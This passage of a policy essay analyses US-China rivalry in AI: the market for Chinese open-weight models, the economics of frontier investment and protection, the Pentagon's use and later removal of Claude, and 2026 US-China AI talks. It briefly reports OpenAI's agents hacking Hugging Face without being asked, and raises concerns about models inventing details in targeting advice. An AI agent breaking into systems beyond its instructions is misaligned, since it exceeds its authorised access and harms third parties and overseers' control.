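OpenRouter attracts buyers who compare prices, while most large companies buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, so its figure is far too high for American business as a whole. Ramp's figure includes platform customers who use no Chinese models and misses companies that run models on their own machines. Menlo's survey is probably the best guide. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which gives it a reason to play down the competition, but its report also contains the figure that Chinese companies' supporters like best. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*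 (岳, 2026) reports that Chinese models receive 89 per cent of what American enterprises spend on open-weight models, and that Kimi alone receives 61 per cent. Meta's Llama, the most popular American open model, receives 7 per cent. Since open models account for only 4 per cent of all spending on models, Chinese models receive about 3.6 per cent of the total.

Politicians have used a much larger number. Senator Tom Cotton told Lutnick in a July letter that, by one estimate, nearly 80 per cent of American start-ups build applications on Chinese models (Cotton, 2026). Start-ups use them more than other companies, and Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* suggests that most American AI start-ups have a Chinese model somewhere in their systems. But a company counts fully towards an estimate like that even if it uses Qwen only to sort its email and Claude for everything else.

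So far, companies that use open models have mostly used them alongside American ones. Ramp found that 96.4 per cent of the businesses on model-serving platforms also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. In June the median company in this group paid $248 per employee for AI, compared with $10.59 at the median AI-buying business. A few companies have built their own models on Chinese ones. Thomson Reuters moved document-review work from Claude to a model it built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the legal software company Harvey built a model on K3 (Nolan, 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*). A ban that covered derived models would force both companies to replace these models.

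### How cheap rivals could reduce frontier investment

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, agrees with Ball about investment. He argues that strong open models force the closed laboratories to accept smaller profit margins, so they have less of their own money to put into the next model. Investors also expect the companies to be worth less in the long run, so raising outside money becomes harder.

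Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion developing a model, which then earns $1.5 billion a month after the cost of serving customers, until a free model of the same quality appears and the profit vanishes. If the free model takes nine months to arrive, the laboratory earns $13.5 billion and recovers its investment, but if it takes five, the laboratory earns only $7.5 billion and loses money. It breaks even at just under seven months, which is within the range of current estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models. In practice, customers don't all leave on the same day, and a laboratory can reuse much of what it learned. But the example shows why a shorter gap could reduce investment even while American models remain the best in the world.

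Lambert welcomes the slowdown. He thinks it would give people more time to deal with new capabilities, and that cheap models would spread the benefits of AI more widely, as long as American companies still made the best ones. If he and Ball are right about the mechanism, Chinese open models already slow American frontier research somewhat, without a treaty or any matching delay in China. A restriction that restored American profits would then speed that research up again, so people who favor slower development would need another reason to support the restriction, such as security.

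### Whether the cheap models are really cheap

In Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that the panic over K3 was overblown as a matter of economics. Downloading a model saves the cost of developing it, but somebody still pays for the chips and electricity that run it. K3 costs $3 per million tokens it reads and $15 per million it writes, compared with $5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

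The cost of a task depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as its price per token. If Sol reads 100,000 tokens and writes 20,000 to fix a program, the task costs $1.10 ($0.50 for reading and $0.60 for writing). With the same number of tokens, K3 would cost $0.60. That saving disappears if K3 reads and writes 1.83 times as many tokens as Sol. If K3 reads the same amount, it can write about 53,000 tokens, or 2.7 times as many as Sol, before it costs more. Thompson reports that K3 uses so many more tokens than Sol that its price advantage is moot, though he gives no multiple. Ball also found K3 "very token hungry".

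The smaller Chinese models are a more serious threat on price. Zhipu charges $0.15 and $0.50 for GLM-5.3-Flash, according to Nolan. At those prices, the same program would cost two and a half cents, and the model could use 44 times as many tokens as Sol before it cost as much. It could not do every job that Sol can, but much corporate work does not need the best model. Lindy's savings show that lower prices can reduce a company's spending in practice.

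Thompson then argues that when several models can do a job equally well, customers care only about cost, and prices settle near the cost of the most expensive supplier the market still needs. Suppliers with lower costs keep the difference as profit. He expects Anthropic and OpenAI to be among them, because they serve customers on a huge scale, use fewer tokens and apply their best models to cutting their own costs. He thinks they charge high prices now because they do not have enough chips to meet demand, and that with more chips they could cut prices and still make money.

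The market data mostly supports Thompson. Menlo found that open models' share of the tokens used by American enterprises rose from 11 to 19 per cent in a year, while their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 per cent. Over the same year, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still increased their combined share of all enterprise AI spending from 50 to 69 per cent. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) reports that running the most capable version of K3 takes a cluster of Nvidia chips worth several million dollars. Some of the capital spending that Ball expected open models to deter would therefore move from training models to running them.

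But the laboratories can cut prices by less than their sales suggest. Menlo estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receive $122.7 billion a year from companies that use AI, and that the industry is spending $102.5 billion a year developing models. The comparison is rough because the second figure includes other developers. The three companies also have to pay for the chips that serve their customers, and a large fall in prices would make them depend more on investors to fund research.

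Some of the pressure on prices comes from American models, and restricting Chinese ones would not remove it. Nolan reports that Fable 5, Anthropic's best model in August, accounted for only 6 per cent of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic. Most of those customers chose an older or smaller Claude model. Ramp's economist concluded that businesses will not pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough.

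### What protection would cost

Thompson's example of such a market can also show what a ban would do. Three suppliers can each produce 10 units, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 a unit. At a price of $20, buyers want 25 units. The first supplier earns $100 in profit, the second earns $50, and the third sells five units without profit. If the government bans the third supplier, only 20 units are left, and the price rises until buyers want no more than that, say to $24. The first supplier's profit rises to $140 and the second's to $90, although neither has improved anything. The extra $80 comes from buyers, who also get five fewer units.

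The amount American laboratories could gain can be roughly estimated from Menlo's figures. Of every 100 million tokens that American enterprises use, closed models supply 81 million at an average of $0.70 per million, a total of $56.70. Chinese open models supply about 17 million at $0.13 per million, a total of $2.20, if their share of open-model tokens matches their share of spending. If buyers moved all those tokens to closed models, they would pay $11.84, and the closed laboratories' revenue would rise by 21 per cent. If buyers kept to their old budgets and used less AI, it would rise by 4 per cent. The actual gain would probably fall between the two, less any spending that moved to American open models. It could be larger if the closed laboratories also raised their prices.

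So a complete ban would bring the laboratories modest extra revenue, while the companies that now use Chinese models would pay up to five times as much for the same tokens. Start-ups would bear a disproportionate share of this cost, because they use these models most. Ball's warnings would instead lead banks and hospitals to stop using Chinese models, while small unregulated companies would carry on using them.

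Economists have long accepted that temporary protection can be worthwhile if a young industry needs time to learn. John Stuart Mill required that the industry eventually survive without help, and Charles Bastable added that the later gains must exceed the cost of protection. Suppose that protection costs buyers $10 billion a year and that the industry, once it has learned, benefits the country by $5 billion a year forever. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, three years of protection cost $24.9 billion in today's money and bring benefits worth $37.6 billion. Six years cost $43.6 billion and bring only $28.2 billion. The policy therefore works only if the government ends protection on time, even though the protected companies have a strong incentive to ask for more.

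American frontier laboratories do not look like a young industry, since they already lead the world, receive most of the money that companies spend on AI, and have raised far more from investors than any Chinese competitor. American developers of open-weight models are closer to Mill's case, since they trail Chinese ones and sell very little. Cotton had them in mind when he proposed banning federal contractors from using Chinese models, which he said would send a "demand signal for American alternatives".

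Steel is a useful comparison because other industries buy it as an input, as start-ups buy AI. Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub (2024) draws the same parallel, noting that nineteenth-century governments protected steel for both growth and national security. In 2018 the Trump administration used a national security law to put tariffs of 25 per cent on imported steel and 10 per cent on aluminium. The US International Trade Commission later estimated that in 2021 American companies produced about $2.2 billion more steel and aluminium because of the tariffs, but the industries that use those metals produced about $3.5 billion less.

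Steel also offers evidence on the incentive to improve. In the 1960s, small American plants called minimills began melting scrap in electric furnaces. They started with cheap products such as reinforcing bars and moved up to better grades. The economists Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker studied the industry from 1963 to 2002 and found that a third of its productivity growth came from minimills replacing older plants. Competition from minimills also forced the traditional mills to become more productive. Cheap open models could put similar pressure on frontier laboratories to cut their costs. The comparison is limited because minimills were domestic competitors and did not copy the traditional mills' research. Even if competition makes a laboratory more efficient, it has less reason to pursue discoveries that will leak to its rivals within months.

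Protection could weaken laboratories' incentive to guard against distillation. Stout argues that restricting open models would shield laboratories from the consequences of their own poor security. A laboratory that loses customers to distilled copies of its model has a reason to detect fraudulent accounts. If Washington bans those copies from the American market, the laboratory loses less from being copied, although the copies still help China.

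Protection is easier to justify when a foreign government subsidizes low prices to drive out competitors and raise prices later. Stout doubts that Chinese models fit this description, because a company can hardly start charging for weights it has given away. But the company can keep its next model closed. Alibaba stopped releasing the weights of its best models for part of 2026, and Moonshot sought up to 30 per cent of what American cloud companies would earn from K3. China could also profit in other industries. Thompson thinks Beijing wants AI to be cheap because China leads in robotics and manufacturing, which become more valuable when anyone can add a good model to them. None of this shows that Chinese companies are selling below cost, which a trade case would have to prove.

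### Other ways to support American models

If the US government mainly fears dependence on China, it could fund American open-weight models. Taxpayers would bear the cost, Congress would vote on it, and start-ups would still have cheap models. This would answer both parts of Manidis's complaint. The cost could be large. Ball says that when he worked in government, people lobbied him for a federal data centre, costing between $10 billion and $1 trillion, where start-ups could train models at a subsidy and give them away. He sees this as a step towards the state providing AI.

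Good American open models would reduce dependence on China, but they would not solve the problem of investment, because they would compete with Anthropic and OpenAI just as Chinese models do. A government that wanted more frontier research for its own sake could fund it directly through contracts or grants, instead of raising the price of AI for everyone else and hoping that the laboratories spend the proceeds on research.

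Thompson's cheaper proposal is to bar American laboratories from forbidding distillation by American companies. The laboratories' terms of service now forbid customers to distil their models. American developers of open models comply, but Chinese developers often do not, so American developers end up learning from Chinese models that were trained on Claude or GPT. Thinking Machines, an American company, used Chinese models to help train its open model Inkling. Thompson's change would help American open models catch up, but it would also let domestic rivals copy frontier models legally, which would further reduce the return on frontier research. Banning Chinese models without this change could set American open models back, because their developers would lose models they now use for training.

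### Rivalry as an argument against rules

Companies can also cite competition with China as a reason not to regulate them. This argument relies on what *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. The paper quotes Vice President JD Vance, who warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and OpenAI, which told the government the next month that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which supporters defended as necessary to avoid losing to China, but it did not become law.

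Abiri, a law professor, says the argument depends on three assumptions: that the speed a country gains from deregulation produces a lasting lead, that rules slow companies down considerably, and that the extra speed makes the country safer on balance. He rejects all three. He argues that capabilities spread within months, that well-designed rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that deregulation makes it easier for hostile users to get help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. He thinks the argument persists because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories.

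His first point is a strong argument against giving up permanent safeguards to gain a few months. But his evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, and such gaps always shrink as models approach the top score on a test. Supporters of deregulation can also argue that a small gap means the United States must not delay at all, though this is right only if there is a point after which the loser can never catch up.

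On the second assumption, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and a review that Abiri cites found that their effects on competitiveness are generally small. This is reassuring about AI rules that require companies to publish information or keep records, but less informative about a government's power to stop a release. The effect of that power would depend on how the review is designed. If every new model waits 30 days for a review while the laboratory works on the next one, each model reaches customers a month late, but the delays do not add up. They do add up if the laboratory has to wait for approval before it can start training the next model.

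Anthropic proposed a law that would let the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, argued against such reviews five weeks later, the day after Moonshot unveiled K3. "Permissionless innovation is how America won the internet," he wrote, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He wanted the government to address risks "in a targeted way". Axios interprets his post as a reply that Beijing will never submit its models to American approval.

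Sacks has identified a real problem. A rule that requires approval for American models but not for K3 would favour K3 in the American market and do nothing about K3's own risks. But K3 is weak evidence that rules had been holding American companies back, because it trailed the best American models and the United States had no such approval law when Moonshot built it. Anthropic also does not fit Abiri's account of companies that want freedom from oversight, because it asked for binding rules on itself as well as restrictions on its Chinese rivals. A company can therefore cite international rivalry to seek protection from competitors without also seeking freedom from oversight.

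Washington could remove much of the unfairness without banning anything by placing safety requirements on whoever sells access to a model. Stout argues that these companies are best placed to detect misuse because they can see accounts, payments and patterns of requests. An American cloud company that hosted K3 would have to meet the same requirements that Anthropic meets for Claude. The rule would not apply to people who run K3 on their own machines.

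## The US military's reliance on commercial AI models

Most businesses lose little by using an older or cheaper model, but American defence officials argue that doing so is too risky for soldiers, because an enemy may have a better one. The US military mostly rents its language models from the companies that Amodei wants to slow down, so slowing them down would also delay new models for the armed forces.

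### Claude in the Iran campaign

The United States launched Operation Epic Fury, an air campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Its staff accessed Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System. American forces also hit 1,000 targets in those 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), and their commander said the scale was nearly double that of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. They carried out about 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

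Maven grew out of a project that the Pentagon started with Google in 2017. Google withdrew after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir took over. In Iran, the system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It then produced a ranked list of targets for a commander and matched military units to missions. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that a user selects an aircraft or other weapon for the target, orders the strike and watches the effects through surveillance feeds.

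Claude sorted and analysed intelligence. CSIS lists generative AI as one of six basic capabilities of Maven, separate from the computer vision that detects objects in images. The speed of the campaign is therefore evidence of the whole system's capabilities, and nobody has published a figure for Claude's contribution to that speed.

The military says that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, but they may have little time to make them. Tech Brew reports that finding targets took 2,000 analysts in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and apparently only about 20 people in the Iran conflict. If 20 people each worked 12 hours to review 1,000 targets, they would have a little over 14 minutes per target. At that pace, they would mostly be relying on the software to be right. The real time per target could be much longer,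 since planners may have prepared many targets before the war and other staff may have checked them.

The White House said that every target was a legitimate military target. The New York Times and other outlets reported that civilian buildings had been destroyed, and critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths. The critics could be right, but the damage alone isn't enough to establish the cause. A strike can hit the wrong place because of an old map, a misread image, a sentence that a language model made up, or a commander's bad decision. Investigators would need to know Maven's output in each case and who checked it.

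Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. These rates provide little direct evidence about Maven, because the benchmark dates from 2025 and asks models to answer from memory, while Maven supplies them with data. The wide range is more relevant. A model can be reliable on one task and poor on the next, and in both cases it writes equally fluent recommendations with precise coordinates. People tend to defer to such output, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

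The campaign shows that the military relied on AI, but it is weaker evidence that AI wins wars. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, found that AI made American airstrikes much faster and more numerous, but this brought no strategic success and did not change how the United States fights.

### Orders to field the newest models

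The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025, according to SiliconANGLE. That July it gave contracts to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a portal where its staff can use commercial models for everyday work.

On 9 January 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth announced in an AI strategy that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, to put the latest models into service within 30 days of their public release and to make this a primary criterion for buying them. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not written in law. Within 180 days, all AI contracts were to permit "any lawful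 use".

Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a system does what its operators intend. He is applying to the military the last premise of the argument from rivalry, that losing the lead would do more harm than haste, but he does not estimate either risk.

On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". They had 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in models from several vendors. He also wanted contracts to ensure that no company could disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. The systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", a standard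 that a seriously misaligned model would not meet.

On 24 June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funds, mostly for defence, but earmarked nothing for the AI software that the president's directives call for, according to Lackey's *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (2026). The request included $21 billion to replace munitions and $17.3 billion for operating costs. The closest item to AI software was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Commands buy most AI software from the same account that pays for training and maintenance, and the war had drained it. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, and he acknowledges the interest.

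Use of AI has grown quickly but unevenly. In June, fewer than half of the department's employees used AI, and it was unclear whether the work they produced with it was any good, according to Rogelberg's *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (2026). By the end of August, GenAI.mil had reached 1.7 million people, according to Michael Aaron Cody's *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026). That is 57 per cent of the three million people Hegseth intended it for, though the count includes anyone who has tried it once.

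### The removal of Claude

Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" led to a dispute with Anthropic, which had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to drop the restrictions. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March, the fourth day of the Iran campaign, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

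During the war, the military was using Claude, a model that its leadership had declared a risk. Shortly before the ban, officials had indicated that they might designate Anthropic as essential to national security. These seemingly contradictory labels both reflect the military's dependence on a model it did not fully control.

Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance would violate fundamental rights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, siding with the government, argued that a company can't embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". His argument is strong where a supplier could cut off a system mid-operation, but weaker against limits both sides know in advance, because the Pentagon can plan around them or buy elsewhere.

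The courts split over the supply-chain risk designations. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend one of them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The judges weighed one company's financial losses against interference in how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down a second designation, which Hegseth had made under a different law. She called it unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company.

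On 25 September the Washington court upheld the first designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. The full court's record suggests it will probably grant one, as Morse wrote on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). The Pentagon could therefore enter December with Claude excluded from its own systems, while Lin's ruling remained in force against the wider bans.

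Replacing Claude took longer than planned. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other models by 10 September, and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The department missed its end-of-August target because Claude was built into several systems, according to 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026). On 5 October, seven months after the removal order, BBC News Mundo reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

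Three weeks later, Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, still doubted that the military had found an adequate replacement for Claude or fully removed it. Michael says Maven's users much prefer the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and find xAI's Grok faster than both, but he has an obvious reason to praise the replacements. Comparing the models on military tasks would be more useful than either opinion.

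The dispute made the Pentagon less dependent on any single developer. On 1 May it raised the number of AI vendors it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Generals and commanders also began calling small AI start-ups, according to *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026). At the end of August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

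But most of these models reach commanders through other companies' software. Every combatant command now uses Maven, which an official quoted in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) said had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Taxpayers funded Maven's development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to run and oversee such systems, especially the data they use. Replacing the model inside Maven took months, and replacing Maven itself would presumably take much longer because commanders would also have to move their data and retrain their staff.

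The Pentagon gave up one of the strongest models available, in the middle of a war, to gain more control over how it uses AI. Hegseth evidently did not think having the best model outweighed everything else. His defenders can argue that the loss was small because OpenAI and Google had models of similar quality. If so, having several good American suppliers protected the military better than a bigger lead for one of them would have.

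### The military case for a fast frontier

The military case against slowing down runs like this:

1. American forces rely on commercial frontier models.
2. Rival forces are fielding AI of their own.
3. A model that falls behind the rival's becomes a weakness in war.
4. American companies must therefore keep advancing as fast as they can, with continued funding.

Officials have made the first three points themselves. When GenAI.mil opened, Michael said there was "no prize for second place in the global race for AI dominance", according to the Department of War. Hegseth wrote that the department could not be using models that were "months or years old". In September Michael said that if the Pentagon's only supplier had fallen behind the frontier, troops would have gone into action with inferior tools.

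None of these statements contains the fourth step. Hegseth wants the military to field what companies have already released, and he counts on their private investors to pay for further progress. Trump comes closer in NSPM-11, where he promises to speed up both the development and the use of AI for national security, but his orders mostly concern purchasing, computing facilities, security, training and tests. Anyone who cites military needs as a reason against pacing the frontier still has to supply the fourth step.

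Public evidence for the second step is thin. Trump writes in NSPM-11 that America's competitors use AI and autonomous systems for military and intelligence purposes "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but he gives no examples. Steckler writes that China is mobilizing its technology and industry to become a world-class military power. In 2024 researchers with links to the Chinese military described ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on Meta's open-weight model Llama. The following year Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, presented an autonomous military vehicle that used DeepSeek's models.

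These examples show that China is experimenting with language models for military purposes, but not how many units have them or how well they would perform in combat. Both projects used open-weight models, so China's armed forces don't need their own frontier laboratory to adopt AI.

The third step is right that a weaker model can be a handicap, but the gap that matters is between the models each side has in service. Suppose that American models are seven months ahead at release. If the Pentagon takes six months to field a new model and the Chinese military takes one, American troops are only two months ahead. Cutting the Pentagon's delay to one month would restore the full seven-month lead without faster research. If American laboratories instead gave up five months of their lead, a Pentagon that met Hegseth's 30-day rule would still be two months ahead.

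Military purchases also cover very little of the cost of frontier research. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that Maven users went through 20 billion tokens a day during the Iran campaign. At the $5 to $30 per million tokens that OpenAI later charged for GPT-5.6 Sol, this would cost $100,000 to $600,000 a day. A year at the higher price would come to about $220 million, plus secure hosting, while Menlo Ventures estimates that companies pay the three biggest American laboratories $122.7 billion a year. The military can therefore depend on frontier models without being able to fund their development, and larger Pentagon budgets for AI would pay mostly for deploying models.

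### Whether adoption matters more than invention

Kane and Chaudhry argue that military competition depends on how broadly a force integrates a technology, rather than on who fields the most advanced version first. One official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that a paid Claude subscription at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, which had no agents, no access to email and no way to connect other software. One person's estimate is weak evidence, but a twelvefold difference is far larger than most people would expect from a slightly newer model. Better connections to government systems could recover much of that time without more advanced models.

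Many other things can hold a military back. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, uses autonomous drones to examine eight bottlenecks. The obstacles he describes include military culture, slow bureaucracy, a weakened industrial base, technical limits and the difficulty of making new systems work with old ones. Drones still need a lot of attention from their pilots. To build them in large numbers, the United States would need alternatives to Chinese components. Those alternatives do not exist yet, and a better language model would not remove the dependence.

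Steckler expects that a total war with China would remove most of these barriers, because leaders would spend more and shorten reviews. But factories, doctrine, training and supply chains would all have to change, and the war might end before they did. A government that takes rivalry with China seriously therefore has good reason to start with these changes, which it can make whether or not frontier AI development slows down.

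Faster adoption creates problems if nobody has time to test the models. The Pentagon's older AI systems do one task and stay the same, so it could test them once and use them for years. Generative models do many tasks and change constantly. Even if only four of the eight vendors released a new generation every four to six months, evaluators would have 8 to 12 models a year to test and 30 days for each. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has not expanded its testing facilities, staff or legal capacity to match the number of vendors. It also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

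Kane and Chaudhry also complain that Trump made no office responsible for assurance, the work of making sure AI systems are safe and reliable. This is a little unfair, because in NSPM-11 he gave the defense secretary (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard testing methods. But they are right that he set aside no money for the work, and standard methods are of limited use if there are too few people to apply them.

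An untested model may not help troops, because operators who don't know when it fails may trust it too much, or may learn to ignore it after a few mistakes. Hegseth could fairly answer that any delay for testing leaves troops with an older model. Steckler recommends modernising testing and oversight instead of eliminating them, since trust will determine how widely soldiers use AI.

Rapid adoption also gives spies more to attack. Cody points out that every new user and connection adds passwords, stored files and opportunities for mistakes. People tend to tell chatbots things they would not put in a form. His concern applies to ordinary office tools as much as to the most advanced models, so the Pentagon would face it even if frontier development stopped. A rival can also distil the public versions of the models without breaking into a military network.

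### Where capability sets the limit

In cyber operations and intelligence analysis, broad adoption is a poor substitute for a better model. An army can deploy a new hacking tool without building a factory, and a weaker model may not be able to do the job however many copies the army runs. Kimi K3, for example, never completed the browser attacks that the best American models often completed. Similarly, if a model can't connect two fragments of an intercepted conversation, giving it to more intelligence analysts will mostly repeat the omission.

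Steckler's evidence is also weaker here. He regards autonomous drones as one of the hardest military uses of AI and accepts that software-only tools are easier to build and spread. The military therefore has a good reason to want the United States to stay ahead in these fields. This supports a limit on pacing much like Amodei's, under which the United States would slow down by no more than its lead unless China did the same.

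Even for hacking, though, a stronger model is useful only if its operators can control it. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face without being asked to. If a military used such agents against an enemy's air defences, they might also break into a hospital's computers or a neutral country's power grid. In a crisis between nuclear powers, the other side might not believe that the intrusion was an accident.

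## The 2026 talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, for example, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. The talks are also a test of the claim that a rival will not restrain itself, although neither government has publicly offered to slow down.

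### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials had met once to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. In May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue, according to Tsinghua University's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares the two governments' accounts of that summit. Both promised "strategic stability", but the White House presented a package of practical deals and Beijing presented a doctrine.

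Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng began the new dialogue in New York in September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Bessent proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. On 24 September Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Hours later Xi stood beside him and said that AI should remain "always under human control".

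The White House put the outcome in writing late the next day. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the announcement of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The next exchange was to take place by November, and the two countries would open a channel for "SI incidents". The White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. For example, Washington might not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, since the attack threatened no government.

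CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel. But Foreign Minister Wang Yi did not mention it in his briefing, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He said only that the two presidents had agreed to make good use of AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology.

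On 26 September, within a day of the White House announcement, Trump told reporters that he "would rather not integrate" American and Chinese work on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later, on the day of the White House Accord with AI companies, he also rejected working with Xi on governing AI. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that he thought cooperation would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones.

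Trump contradicted himself less than it seems, because two countries can report accidents to each other without sharing technology or slowing down. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, made the same distinction when he said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A joint limit on the pace of AI development would go well beyond what that condition allows.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips. Trump again opposed global regulation and Xi again asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The tone was warm, but Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that they did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export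 controls.

The main result on AI came out the next day, when Bessent said in a television interview that the presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

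Bessent also described the promise in two ways, as human involvement in "any" military decision and as a ban on autonomy for "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first version but probably not the second. Even a clear promise would be hard to check, because a country can connect a weapon to a human operator for a demonstration and disconnect it in a war. Rendall and colleagues mention a precedent for automation under pressure, the Soviet "dead hand" system for launching nuclear missiles if the leadership were killed.

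The two governments have committed in writing to talk and to report accidents. The evidence for the pledge on military AI is Bessent's spoken account, and the pledge would not slow anyone's research. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Beijing's position

Chinese officials say they want to cooperate on AI, and they called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). They do not say they want to slow down. Wang said the two countries should use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other. He also said that fairness meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". That would rule out Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and negotiate afterwards, as well as any deal that kept China in second place.

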